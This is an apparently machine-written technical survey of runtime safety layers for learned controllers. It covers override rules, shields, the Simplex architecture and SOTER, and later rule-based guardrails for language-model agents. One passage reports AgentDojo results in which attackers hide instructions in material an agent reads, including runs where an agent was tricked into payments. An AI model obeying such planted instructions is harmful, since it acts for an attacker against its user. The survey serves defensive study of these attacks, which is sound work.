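# Runtime shields and other safety overrides for learned controllers, compared with scenario-based specifications

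## Learned controllers and the overrides placed around them

A learned controller is a program, usually a neural network, that is trained to choose actions for a machine or computer system instead of following rules written by a programmer. It may do well in nearly every situation and still choose a dangerous action in a few. Engineers therefore often add a safety layer, a component outside the controller that can block or replace its actions while the system runs. Researchers in formal verification, control engineering and software design have all built safety layers, which differ in the guarantees they provide and in how much information about the environment they require beforehand.

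### The controller and its loop

A controller is a function from observations to actions, which researchers call a policy. *Guarded Deep Learning using Scenario-Based Modeling* (Katz, 2020) gives a small example. Its network has two inputs, x1 and x2, three hidden neurons, and two outputs, y1 and y2, which are scores for two actions. Each hidden neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results, and passes on the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. The controller takes the action with the higher score. For x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 the scores are 1 and 0, so it takes y1. For x1 = 0 and x2 = 1 they are 0 and 3, so it takes y2. A person can trace every case in a network this small. In a network with thousands or millions of weights, an engineer can still compute the output for any single input but cannot go through the outputs for all of them.

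The controller receives an observation from its environment and issues an action, the environment changes, and the controller receives a new observation. The usual model of this loop is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and a transition function T, where T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a delivery drone on a grid of city cells. If the drone chooses "north" in a cell close to a building, it moves north with probability p, and with probability 1 − p the southwest wind carries it diagonally into the building.

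Most of these controllers are trained by reinforcement learning. The network tries actions in this loop, receives rewards, and shifts towards the policy with the largest expected total reward.

### Why good averages leave rare bad decisions

Maximizing expected reward does not rule out rare failures, because a crash in one run out of ten thousand hardly changes the average. Engineers can penalize unsafe actions, which often helps, but Könighofer and colleagues point out that an agent may still choose an unsafe action even after it has finished exploring and takes the actions it rates best. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add that a hand-designed penalty may miss part of what makes an action unsafe, and that trained controllers perform poorly in states unlike those they met in training.

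Testing can miss such a fault. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained more than 250 agents on the simple task of steering to a target in a two-dimensional world with obstacles. They kept the five best, which reached the target in 91% to 97% of runs and had no collisions in 100 random trials. They then applied formal verification to these five networks, using a solver to search the whole range of possible inputs for one that leads to a forbidden output. The solver found such an input for each network. In a separate measurement without any protection, the five agents had collision rates between 0.21% and 0.62%. A clean test record is weak evidence against rates this low, because a controller that crashes in one trial out of 300 has about a 72% chance of getting through 100 trials without a crash.

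An earlier study, *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (2022), examined 780 robot navigation policies trained with three algorithms. It found that 778 violated at least one of six properties, three about collisions and three about endless loops. The researchers confirmed results of this kind on a physical robot. In both findings, a solver proved that bad inputs exist but did not establish how often the system will meet them. Still, the failures occurred on easy tasks with standard training methods.

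The feedback loop makes matters worse because a controller's actions determine which states it meets next. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) notes that a policy can look sound at each step and still end in a violation, because small errors compound over a long run.

Driverless cars are a looser parallel. Waymo says that its cars crash far less often than people do (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). In November 2026 California nevertheless restricted the company's freeway driving. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that the regulator acted because the cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones.

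Finding a network's faults by verification in order to repair them is computationally hard. A successful search identifies an input on which the network acts badly, but it doesn't provide a better action for that input, as a safety layer does.

### Safety and liveness properties

What a safety layer can enforce depends on the kind of requirement. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave the definitions of these kinds that computer scientists still use. It treats a run of a system as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as the set of sequences that satisfy a requirement.

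A safety property is a requirement that something bad never happens. Formally, P is a safety property if every run σ that violates P has a finite prefix such that all runs beginning with that prefix also violate P. "The drone never collides" is a safety property because a collision happens at a definite moment and nothing afterwards undoes it.

A liveness property P requires that something good eventually happens. Formally, every finite opening part α of a run has at least one continuation β such that the complete run αβ satisfies P. "The drone eventually reaches its destination" is a liveness property because, however long the drone has been flying, it could still arrive. "The drone arrives within 30 minutes" is a safety property because a drone that hasn't arrived when the 30 minutes are up has already violated it.

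Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of single runs is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. A safety layer can step in before a collision, but it can never observe that a liveness property has failed, because it has only a finite history to go on. At best, it can keep the system out of states from which success is impossible, for instance by preventing the drone from draining its battery on the way. The collision requirement alone does not ensure that the drone reaches its destination, since a drone that never takes off also satisfies it.

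### Specification and environment model

Specifications and environment models are easy to confuse. A specification states precisely which behaviours are allowed. An environment model describes how the world may respond to each action, and a safety layer uses it to predict what could happen next. For the drone, "do not crash into a building" is the specification. The environment model includes the possibility that wind pushes the drone northeast when it heads north.

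*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) explicitly separates the model from the specification. The model keeps the Markov decision process's information about which states can follow which, but drops the probabilities and rewards. The specification is a set of safe states for each time step. Either can be wrong while the other is right. A shield with a faulty specification enforces the wrong requirement, while one with a faulty model approves actions that lead to harm even if the specification is correct. Krasowski and colleagues accept a coarse model as long as it covers everything safety-relevant that the real system can do, even if it also allows environment behavior that cannot occur in reality.

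### Where a safety layer sits and how it acts

A safety layer can act before or after the controller chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the controller a list of allowed actions to choose from. A post-shield replaces the chosen action if it is unsafe. Post-shields are generally easier to attach because the controller does not need to be able to accept a list.

Krasowski and colleagues sort the methods further by what happens to the action. They start from a check φ(s, a), which equals 1 if the layer can verify that action a is safe in state s, and 0 otherwise. The check may reject a safe action but must never pass an unsafe one.

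Masking acts before the controller chooses an action. The layer removes every action with φ = 0, and the controller chooses from the rest. If a controller gives three actions the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and only the first fails the check, the probabilities of the other two rise to 2/3 and 1/3, keeping their proportions.

In replacement, the safety layer checks an action after the controller has chosen it. If the action passes, it goes through unchanged. Otherwise the layer substitutes a safe action, which need not resemble the original and may be chosen at random or produced by a fixed fail-safe controller, such as one that brakes. Jin and colleagues observe that finding this one safe action often takes less computation than working out the whole safe set for a mask.

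Projection also acts after the controller has chosen a command, and executes the safe command closest to that choice. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) gives the usual formula, in which π(x) is the command proposed in state x and the layer executes the u that minimises the distance ‖π(x) − u‖ among all commands in the safe set for x. If the proposed steering value is 0.8 and the safe values run from −1 to 0.5, the layer executes 0.5. Projection therefore needs a meaningful distance between actions, which steering angles and motor thrusts have, but there is no obvious distance between "start job 3" and "start job 5".

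### The override rule

The simplest safety layer is a single rule. Katz defines an override rule as a triple (P, Q, α), where P is a condition on the network's input, Q is a condition on its output, and α is an action. If the input satisfies P and the output satisfies Q, the system takes action α, even if the network selected a different one.

Katz's example for the small network above is the rule

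(x1 > 0 and x2 < x1, true, y2).

The rule selects y2 if x1 is positive and x2 is below x1. Since Q is "true", whether the rule applies does not depend on the network's output. On the input x1 = 1, x2 = 0, the network selects y1, P holds, and the rule changes the action to y2. If Q were "the score of y2 is above 10", the rule would not apply to this input, because y2 scores 0.

The definition contains no environment model and no look-ahead, so whoever writes the rule must already have worked out that α is the right action wherever P and Q hold. The triple does not record that reasoning. It also does not specify what happens when two rules apply at once and call for different actions.

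### A cart on a track

A small example, invented for illustration, makes it possible to set the approaches side by side. A cart has d free cells ahead of it and a speed v of 0, 1, 2 or 3. In each step:

- the controller observes d and v and changes v by −1, 0 or +1, though v never goes below 0 or above 3;
- the cart then moves v cells at its new speed, so that d shrinks by v;
- the cart crashes if d falls below 0.

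The environment model is the rule for updating v and d. From d = 9 and v = 1, for instance, the action +1 gives v = 2 and then d = 7. The specification is that d never falls below 0.

### Five approaches and where they part

Programmers of applied systems write checks by hand into the code that calls the learned controller. Katz cites as examples DeepRM, which assigns computing resources to waiting jobs, and Pensieve, which picks bit rates for streamed video. In runtime assurance, control engineers keep a simple, trusted backup controller ready. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) defines the method as switching to that backup when the system leaves its operating envelope. Bloem, Könighofer and others in formal methods compute a shield automatically from a specification and an environment model. Control theorists such as Ames, Wabersich and Zeilinger build safety filters, which change a continuous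 command only as much as safety requires. Katz, building on work by David Harel and colleagues, proposes writing override rules as scenarios, small programs that each describe one wanted or unwanted behaviour.

The term "shield" has several overlapping meanings. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) notes that roboticists use "runtime shielding" for a filter that minimally changes or overrides an action, while in formal methods a shield may be a controller computed from a specification in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. Katz mentions "shields" as another word for override rules in general. The formal-methods sense is the most useful because it distinguishes a safety layer by how it is produced.

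Three disagreements lie behind the names. One is about what a guarantee may rest on. A shield's guarantee covers every behaviour in its environment model, but no longer holds if the real world does something the model leaves out. A hand-written check needs no such model, but relies only on its author's judgement. *Towards Safe World Models* warns against giving the same "safety" label to a proof about an abstraction, a result that assumes bounded disturbances, and a successful hardware trial.

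People also disagree about who should be able to read and change the rules. Katz expects that many faults will appear only after deployment, so engineers will keep adding and revising rules for as long as the system runs. Katz therefore considers it important that people can understand each rule on its own. In the shield approach, engineers revise the specification or the model, and a program recomputes the shield.

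The remaining dispute is about the drawbacks of overriding the controller. Each override replaces an action the controller had learned to prefer, which may have been better, and the check itself takes computing time. Overrides during training also change what the controller learns, and researchers have reported both faster and slower learning as a result.

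## Hand-written checks in the controller's code

The simplest safety layer is an if-statement in the program that calls the network. An engineer sees the learned controller make a bad decision, works out what it should have done, and adds an override rule in a few lines of code.

### DeepRM and the job that does not exist

At each step, the network in the job scheduler DeepRM either picks a job from the queue to receive processors and memory or chooses "pass", which starts nothing and leaves time for running jobs to finish and free their resources. As Katz recounts, DeepRM's developers reported that the network might request resources for a job that was not in the queue. They added Python code that looks for this case and changes the choice to "pass". As an override rule for slot i of the queue, the code amounts to

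(slot i is empty, slot i has the highest score, pass).

The rule needs only the queue's contents and the network's choice, both of which the program already has. It requires no prediction, because a request for a missing job is wrong whatever happens next. "Pass" is harmless for a single step, though perhaps not for many. If the queue and the running jobs stayed the same, a network that always takes its highest-scoring action would pick the same empty slot again, and the real jobs would keep waiting.

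DeepRM and the video-streaming system Pensieve contain other rules of this kind. Katz notes that DeepRM may need more of them, because researchers found further undesirable behaviour in it after its release.

An engineer can write these checks without an environment model and can treat the network as a black box. The checks compare only a few values, which takes almost no time relative to evaluating the network. The team doesn't have to retrain the network or recompute a shield, so it can often write, test and release a fix within hours of seeing the fault. Ashrov and Katz (2023), in *Enhancing Deep Learning with Scenario-Based Override Rules*, call hand-crafted guards an appealing way to override a network's "clear mistakes", and scheduling a job that does not exist is one such mistake.

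### Katz's objections to rules in ordinary code

Katz objects that developers write these rules as unrestricted code around the network. As the rules multiply, they can become hard to understand or extend. When several apply at once, it may be unclear which one prevails, in what order the program should check them, and whether they interact. Complicated conditions can also hide part of the system's logic where other developers do not expect to find it.

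The cart from the previous section shows how the order of rules can matter. Suppose one rule sets the action to −1 whenever d is 3 or less, so the cart slows down near the end of its track. Another engineer later adds a rule that sets the action to +1 whenever v = 0, so the cart does not get stuck. Each rule looks reasonable when read alone, but both apply when the cart stands at the end of the track, with d = 0 and v = 0. If the newer rule comes last in the file, it overwrites the older one, and the cart accelerates and crashes. If the older rule comes last, the cart stays where it is.

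A defender of plain code can reply that the program's behaviour is never ambiguous, since Python executes statements in a definite order, so the team only has to choose that order deliberately. It can keep all overrides in one module, agree that the first matching rule wins, log every override, and write a test for each rule. For three or four rules this is probably enough, and it may well take less effort than learning a new modelling framework. Katz gives no figures on how often tangled overrides have caused failures.

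The reply gets weaker as the list of rules grows. Four rules form 6 pairs that might conflict, while 25 rules form 300, and a hurried engineer can ignore the team's conventions because the programming language doesn't enforce them. Katz proposes rewriting rules such as DeepRM's as scenarios.

### Why a one-step check fails for the cart

Tidier code would not help with a different weakness, which can affect a single, perfectly clear rule. Consider the check "block any action that crashes on this step". If v′ is the speed after the action, the check blocks the action when d − v′ is negative. At d = 3 and v = 2, it permits all three actions:

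| Action | New speed | Free cells left | Can the cart still stop in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | yes |
| +1 | 3 | 0 | no |

If the controller accelerates, the cart reaches d = 0 and v = 3. Braking would then lower its speed to 2 and take d to −2, while the other two actions would leave the speed at 3 and take d to −3. The check blocks all three actions but has no alternative to offer, and the cart crashes. The controller had taken no forbidden action before this point, so obeying a check without look-ahead does not guarantee safety.

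An engineer can repair this rule by hand. A cart moving at speed 3 covers 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 more cells while it brakes, so the check should allow speed 3 only if at least three cells will remain. But to work this out, the engineer has reasoned about how the cart moves, and so has used an environment model without writing it down. That reasoning is easy for a cart on a track but much harder for a car in traffic.

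DeepRM's rule avoids this problem because the program can always refuse a request for a missing job without making matters worse. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) generalizes this point to gates, which are safety layers that check each proposed action before it takes effect. Assuming that blocking an action has no effect on the outside world, Ray proves that a gate can enforce a policy without ever disturbing compliant behaviour if and only if the policy is a safety property and the gate can recognize which histories have not yet violated it. The gate enforces such a policy by refusing every action that would cause a violation at the next step.

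A daily limit on payments to one person is an example. The gate adds the proposed payment to the day's total and refuses it if the sum is over the limit. A refusal leaves the total unchanged, so it never leads to a state from which a violation is unavoidable. The moving cart, by contrast, keeps rolling when the gate refuses a command, so its state still changes. Ray's theorem also assumes that the gate's checks on each action give correct results. This is reasonable for a payment total but less so for checking whether an email contains private information.

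### Rule languages for language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model decides which software tools to use, for instance to send email, run code or transfer money. Each request to use a tool is a tool call. Refusing a tool call often changes nothing, so hand-written checks suit these agents well.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a small language for such checks. Each rule names a trigger, a condition to check, and an enforcement action. In one example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the enforcement action is to ask the user for confirmation. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a fixed action, or make the language model re-examine its plan. All the rules have the same form and are separate from the agent's main code, which partly addresses Katz's worries about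 tangled and hidden logic. However, the conditions are still Python functions, and the difficult part of a rule may be inside one of them. AgentSpec's formal definition also applies the enforcement actions of every activated rule, with no priority among the rules.

Wang and colleagues tested rules that they had written by hand from descriptions of the risks, in three settings:

- They gave a code-writing agent 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories. It tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these, or 79%. In two categories the agent's code did not contain the fault that the instruction asked for. Without those categories the share is 91%, in line with the paper's headline figure of over 90%.
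- A simulated household robot received hazardous tasks in ten categories, such as fire and breakage. Without rules it completed up to 79% of the tasks in a category, and with them it completed none.
- The driving system Apollo went through eight scenarios in which it had broken a traffic law or become stuck. With the rules, it passed every run.

These results show that people can usually write a rule against a hazard they know about. The results are weaker evidence about hazards no one has thought of.

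The rules also caught harmless behaviour. The researchers inspected the 333 flagged programs and judged 58 of them, about one in six, to be harmless. In these cases the rule would have prompted the user unnecessarily. The household robot completed 58.62% of its safe tasks without rules and 54.26% with them.

### From a written policy to rules

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses a language model to translate an organization's existing written policies into rules. A person first prepares a fixed list of conditions, such as "the user has confirmed", with code to evaluate each one. The language model then matches sentences of the policy to conditions and tools. The rules include prohibitions, which block a tool while a condition holds, and preconditions, which block a tool until a condition holds. When information is missing, a precondition blocks the call and a prohibition lets it through.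 NOMOS takes its facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, so an agent cannot get past a rule by claiming that the customer has agreed.

Yu and colleagues tested the rules on simulated customer service for an airline and a retailer. They counted violations with a separate, hand-written set of rules to avoid grading NOMOS by its own standard. NOMOS reduced the share of state-changing calls that violated the policy from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline agent and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retail agent. Most of the violations it prevented were changes made without the customer's confirmation. Under a looser reading of that requirement, in which a single "yes" may cover several announced changes, the rates without NOMOS drop to 36.8% and 13.6%, and the improvement is smaller but still large.

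The airline agent also made fewer changes under the rules, 116 instead of 353. But it completed 47.6% of its tasks, up from 39.2%, because many of the blocked changes would have spoiled the task. This improvement was not statistically significant for single attempts, but it was when the agent had to succeed two, three or four times in a row. For the retailer, task success hardly changed.

The drawbacks were greater in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded and the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed when there was no attack.

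| Setting | Attacks that succeeded, without and with rules | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5%, 0.0% | 79.2%, 70.8% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 70.5%, 0.0% | 90.5%, 14.3% |
| Travel | 10.0%, 3.6% | 75.0%, 70.0% |
| Workspace (email, files, calendar) | 7.3%, 0.0% | 87.5%, 65.0% |

The main rule in these settings forbids the agent from writing to a person, channel or address that the user has not named. It defeats most attacks because the attacker's address does not appear in the user's request. But many legitimate Slack tasks require the agent to read something and act on what it finds, and the rule does not distinguish these tasks from an attack. AgentDojo has no written policies, so the researchers wrote their own, and for the three settings other than banking they designed parts of the system with the benchmark in mind. The banking result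 also leaves out some harm. In 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent was tricked into paying someone already in the account's history, which the policy allows.

A person and a program can make the same mistake when turning a policy into rules. The airline's policy says that customers cannot modify basic economy flights, but it does let them change cabin. A single tool handles both requests, and both the compiled rule and the hand-written reference rules blocked that tool for every basic economy booking. The reference rules therefore agreed with all 228 of the airline refusals that Yu and colleagues compared, including the wrong ones. The researchers found the error only when they had a second language model review the refusals and checked the disputed cases against the policy.

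These checks take very little time to run. AgentSpec took 1 to 3 milliseconds to evaluate its conditions, while the agents took about 10 to 25 seconds per run. NOMOS took about 3 microseconds per decision. When Yu and colleagues instead had a language model read the conversation before each state-changing call, the average simulation took 37.1 seconds, compared with 21.3 seconds under NOMOS. None of these figures includes the time a user spends answering requests for confirmation.

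### Rules written by a language model

Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write AgentSpec rules. These rules caught 87.26% of the risky code in cases the model had not seen. For the household robot, they report a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%, which would mean that nearly all the tasks the rules stopped were hazardous but that the rules missed 29% of the hazards. However, they also give 95.56% as the share of risky cases stopped, which is inconsistent with that recall. In driving, the rules prevented the failure in five of eight scenarios.

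Some of the model's rules were too narrow, protecting only the files named in the examples and leaving similar ones exposed. Others were too broad. A rule against dangerous pouring banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. Another made the car stop suddenly for any obstacle within five meters, whereas the human-written rule adjusted the car's following and overtaking distances.

Yu and colleagues found that many model-written rules had a more basic problem and could not work at all. For example, the model turned the retailer's instruction to authenticate each customer first into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer had logged in, including the two tools that perform the login. When the researchers turned off all their checks on the rules, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work for this or a similar reason. The checks are simple comparisons of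 names. One removes a tool from a rule's list if the rule depends on that tool to satisfy its condition.

With the checks on, the model's 10 airline rules did at least as well as 16 hand-written ones, with 47.6% of tasks completed against 42.8%. A rule can still pass every check and have the wrong meaning. In a trial with a telephone company's policy, the instruction to make sure a bill is overdue before requesting payment became a ban on requesting payment while a bill is overdue. Replaying old conversations exposed the error, because the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs. The checks mostly examine rules one at a time, so two rules can pass even if each blocks a tool that the other requires, the kind of interaction Katz warned about.

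### Adding look-ahead

Some agents act in a world that keeps moving after a rule blocks an action, so they have the same problem as the cart. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025) criticize AgentSpec for this in *ProbGuard*, arguing that a rule against collisions is of little use once a collision is unavoidable. AgentSpec's hand-written collision rule does apply earlier, when the vehicle ahead is less than 10 meters away, but a person chose that distance and it is the same at every speed.

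Newer systems check more than individual calls. According to *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), VIGIL checks the order of calls and how values pass between them. *MENTOR* (2026) describes a system that turns a written manual into a graph and marks which calls at each point are unsafe and which advance the task.

ProbGuard estimates danger from recorded runs. It reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen, and counts how often one situation follows another. It uses these counts to calculate the probability that the system will stay safe, and intervenes when that probability falls below a threshold.

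In seven driving scenarios, ProbGuard with a threshold of 0.3 gave warnings between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violation and raised no false alarms on safe drives. A threshold of 0.7 gave up to 38.66 seconds of warning but raised an alarm on every safe drive. Halting the household robot whenever the estimated probability of staying safe fell below 0.9 cut unsafe outcomes from 40.63% to 2.60%, but task completion fell from 59.38% to 10.42%. When ProbGuard warned the language model instead of halting the robot, task completion was 47.74%, and 14.07% of outcomes were unsafe.

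## A trusted backup controller that takes over

Blocking a dangerous command helps little if no safe command can replace it, as happened with the cart at d = 0 and v = 3. Control engineers avoid this problem by first building a simple controller that they can prove safe. They then work out the states from which it can still keep the system safe, and let the learned controller run only while the system stays in those states.

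### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design for runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), Simplex was originally meant to let engineers test complex new controllers on safety-critical systems and update control software while a system was running. A neural network controller poses much the same problem as an untested one.

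Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, describe three parts:

- an advanced controller, which performs well but which nobody has verified (here, the learned controller);
- a baseline controller, which is the backup controller;
- a decision module, which determines which of the two is in control.

Engineers need to verify only the backup controller and the decision module. The proof holds however the network behaves, so they can retrain or replace the network without redoing it. The proof does depend on a correct model of the system and accurate sensor readings.

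The proof uses a set R of recoverable states, from which the backup can keep the system safe forever. Let f(s, a) be the state that follows when the system takes action a in state s, and let β(s) be the backup's action in s. R is the largest set of safe states such that f(s, β(s)) is in R whenever s is in R. If the learned controller proposes an action a for which f(s, a) is outside R, the decision module switches to the backup. A system that starts in R never leaves it, because the decision module accepts only actions that keep the system in R, and the backup's actions also keep it there.

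R depends on the backup. A backup that can steer as well as brake can get a car out of more situations than one that can only brake. R always lies within the winning region, which is the set of states from which at least one controller could stay safe whatever the environment does. With a crude backup, R may cover only a small part of that region.

Phan and colleagues list several ways to do the check. If the model predicts a single outcome, the decision module can simulate one step and check whether the result is in R. If several outcomes are possible, it can compute all the states reachable within one step. A method that needs less computation is to shrink R by the furthest the state can move in one step, and switch whenever the current state is outside the smaller set. This method ignores the proposed action, so it also rejects some harmless actions.

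### An emergency brake for the cart

The simplest backup for the cart is "always brake", which applies −1 at every step until the cart stands still. From speed v, the cart moves v − 1 cells in the first step, v − 2 in the second, and so on. It therefore needs

(v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 + 0 = v(v − 1)/2

cells to stop. The recoverable states are those with d ≥ v(v − 1)/2. The cart needs no free cells at speed 0 or 1, one at speed 2, and three at speed 3.

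The decision module applies this condition to the state after the proposed action. If the new speed is v′, the cart first moves v′ cells and then needs another v′(v′ − 1)/2 to stop. The module therefore accepts the action only if d is at least v′(v′ + 1)/2. At d = 3 and v = 2, this gives:

| Proposed action | New speed v′ | Free cells required | Decision at d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 1 | accept |
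| 0 | 2 | 3 | accept |
| +1 | 3 | 6 | switch to the backup |

If the learned controller proposes +1, the backup takes over and brakes. The cart moves to d = 2 at speed 1, and stops there in the next step. A check for an immediate crash would have allowed the acceleration. The decision module also looks only one step ahead, but it compares the result with R, which accounts for all the braking needed afterwards.

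### Handing control back

In Sha's design, as Phan and colleagues describe it, the backup stays in control after a takeover until someone manually re-enables the other controller. This is reasonable for testing a prototype, but in ordinary use a single mistake would leave the cart standing at d = 2.

Returning control too early causes a different problem. Suppose the network always proposes +1, and the decision module returns control as soon as a proposal passes the check. After the backup stops the cart at d = 2, the network accelerates it to speed 1 and the backup stops it again. The same thing happens once more, and the cart ends up stopped at d = 0. The cart never crashes, but control switches between the network and the backup at every step.

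Phan and colleagues propose two stricter conditions for returning control to the network. The decision module can simulate the network for a number of steps and return control only if no takeover would occur in that time. Alternatively, it can wait until the system is a chosen distance from the states that require a switch to the backup controller. The choice affects how smoothly the system runs but not its safety, since the decision module still checks every action after the return.

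A takeover can also be abrupt. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) expresses the command as a weighted sum, W₁ times the advanced controller's output plus W₂ times the backup's. In classical Simplex, the weights jump from 1 and 0 to 0 and 1. The dynamic-weighted strategy also allows values in between, which blend the two commands. But a blended command needs its own safety check, because it is not the command that engineers verified. If the network steers left around a post and the backup steers right, an equal blend would send the vehicle straight into the post.

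### Neural Simplex and retraining after a takeover

A network that regains control unchanged will probably repeat its mistake, so Phan and colleagues retrain it while the backup is in charge. At each step the network still computes an action, and a simulator predicts the result without the real system carrying it out. The network receives a large penalty if the action was unrecoverable and its usual reward otherwise, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates the network's weights.

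The researchers tested this penalty on an inverted pendulum, a pole that the controller has to keep upright, against a method that replaces each unrecoverable action during training and lets the network learn from the replacement. After a million training steps, they ran the networks from 1,000 starting positions. The networks trained on replacements proposed an unrecoverable action in every run, on average about 15 steps into the 500-step run, while those trained with the penalty never proposed one. A likely reason is that a network that learns only from corrected actions gets no information about how bad its own choices were.

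The main experiment used a simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. Its top speed was 0.8 metres per second and its strongest braking was 1.6 metres per second squared. A vehicle that brakes at a constant rate a from speed v travels v²/(2a) before it stops, the continuous counterpart of the cart's v(v − 1)/2. At the rover's top speed, this is 0.2 metres. The researchers added a safety distance of 0.2 metres, and another 0.01 metres for obstacles that protrude between two sensor beams. The rover was therefore recoverable at full speed if its nearest sensor reading was at least 0.41 metres.

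The backup stopped the rover, turned it to a randomly chosen safe heading, and drove on. The network regained control once the nearest reading was at least 0.81 metres. The extra 0.4 metres, which is the distance the rover covers in five time steps at full speed, prevented rapid switching between the network and the backup.

In 10,000 runs from random starting points, the backup took over in 456 and was in control for a total of 70,974 steps, each of which produced one update to the network. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without the backup from 1,000 starting points:

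| Outcome | Before retraining | After about 71,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the target | 865 | 970 |
| Would have required a takeover | 100 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 22 |

These 71,000 updates helped more than three million further samples of ordinary training, probably because the updates concentrated on situations the rover got into. The obstacles were in the same places during training and testing, so the gains may be smaller elsewhere. The remaining eight runs show that the rover still needed the backup after retraining.

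A second experiment simulated an artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes. The controller cannot counteract an excessive dose, so the backup can only switch off the pump, and it must do so before the dose becomes dangerous. The researchers deliberately undertrained the network. Run alone, it reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs, and after retraining it did so in none. The original controller was unusually bad, so this result is weak evidence of how much a better one would improve. The guarantee also covers only low blood sugar, because switching off the pump does not help keep blood sugar below the upper limit of the safe range.

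### SOTER and the timing of a takeover

*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) presents a programming framework for robots that, unlike Phan and colleagues' check, doesn't need the network's next action. The programmer supplies an untrusted controller, a safe controller and tests for the safe states, and the compiler generates the decision module. Once every period Δ, the module considers every state the robot could reach within 2Δ under any possible commands, and switches to the safe controller if any of those states is unsafe.

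The look-ahead is 2Δ because a danger that arises just after one check may go unnoticed for nearly a full period, and the safe controller may need up to another period before it acts. Besides requiring that both controllers run at least once every Δ, Desai and colleagues set three conditions:

- From any state in the safe set, the safe controller keeps the robot in that set forever.
- The safe controller eventually brings the robot into a smaller, "safer" set and keeps it there for at least Δ.
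- From the safer set, no sequence of commands can take the robot out of the safe set within 2Δ.

The untrusted controller regains control once the robot is in the safer set. Desai and colleagues prove that a robot that meets these conditions never leaves the safe set. The proof does not rely on the second condition, which ensures that the untrusted controller regains control.

Allowing for any possible command makes the switch cautious. In the cart example, suppose Δ is one step and the safe set is the cart's recoverable states. At speed 2, the worst the network could do in two steps is accelerate to speed 3 and stay there, which uses six cells and leaves the cart needing three more to stop. The network therefore keeps control only if d is at least 9. Under the check on individual actions, it could hold speed 2 with only three free cells. When d is between 3 and 8, a good network would often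 lose control unnecessarily. A shorter Δ makes the switch less cautious but can make the two controllers alternate more often. Desai and colleagues leave the choice of Δ to the programmer.

The researchers compared average flight times for a drone that flew between four points. The fast controller alone took 10 seconds but sometimes hit obstacles, and the safe controller alone took 24 seconds. SOTER, which switched between them, took 14 seconds, so it kept most of the fast controller's speed advantage. The fast controller was the off-the-shelf PX4 autopilot, but the researchers saw similarly dangerous deviations in a separate test of a controller built from data.

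Different components can have different backups. Desai and colleagues protected the drone's battery with a second module, which lands the drone if the charge left after 2Δ of the heaviest possible use might not be enough to land from its maximum height. A third module guarded a route planner that they had deliberately given bugs. The guarantees of separate modules can be combined as long as the modules control different outputs. Desai and colleagues leave open the harder case in which a takeover in one module requires another to switch too.

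They then simulated 104 hours of flight, covering about 1,500 kilometres. The safe controllers took over and averted a possible failure 109 times, while the untrusted controllers controlled the drone more than 96% of the time. But the drone crashed 34 times. Each time, the decision module had switched correctly, but the computer did not run the safe controller soon enough. The proof assumes that the controller runs on time, which an ordinary operating system does not ensure. Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system would prevent these crashes, but they had not yet tried one. About one crash for every three successful takeovers is a poor result for a system with a safety proof, especially as the simulated city had no wind and its obstacles were fixed and known in advance.

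*SOTER on ROS* (2020), which applies the framework to more robots, reports that much of the software is reusable, but that programmers have to write the task planners and safety modules separately for each application.

### Ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The US Air Force has used a similar switch in F-16 fighters since 2014. In its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, a human pilot has the role of the advanced controller. The system compares the terrain with the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now. It commands the recovery if that path would hit the terrain profile, a programme manager told Air & Space Forces Magazine. This is essentially the Simplex test, with a single fixed manoeuvre as the backup. According to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright, pulls into a climb at five times the force of gravity, and returns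 control to the pilot once the aircraft is on a safe path.

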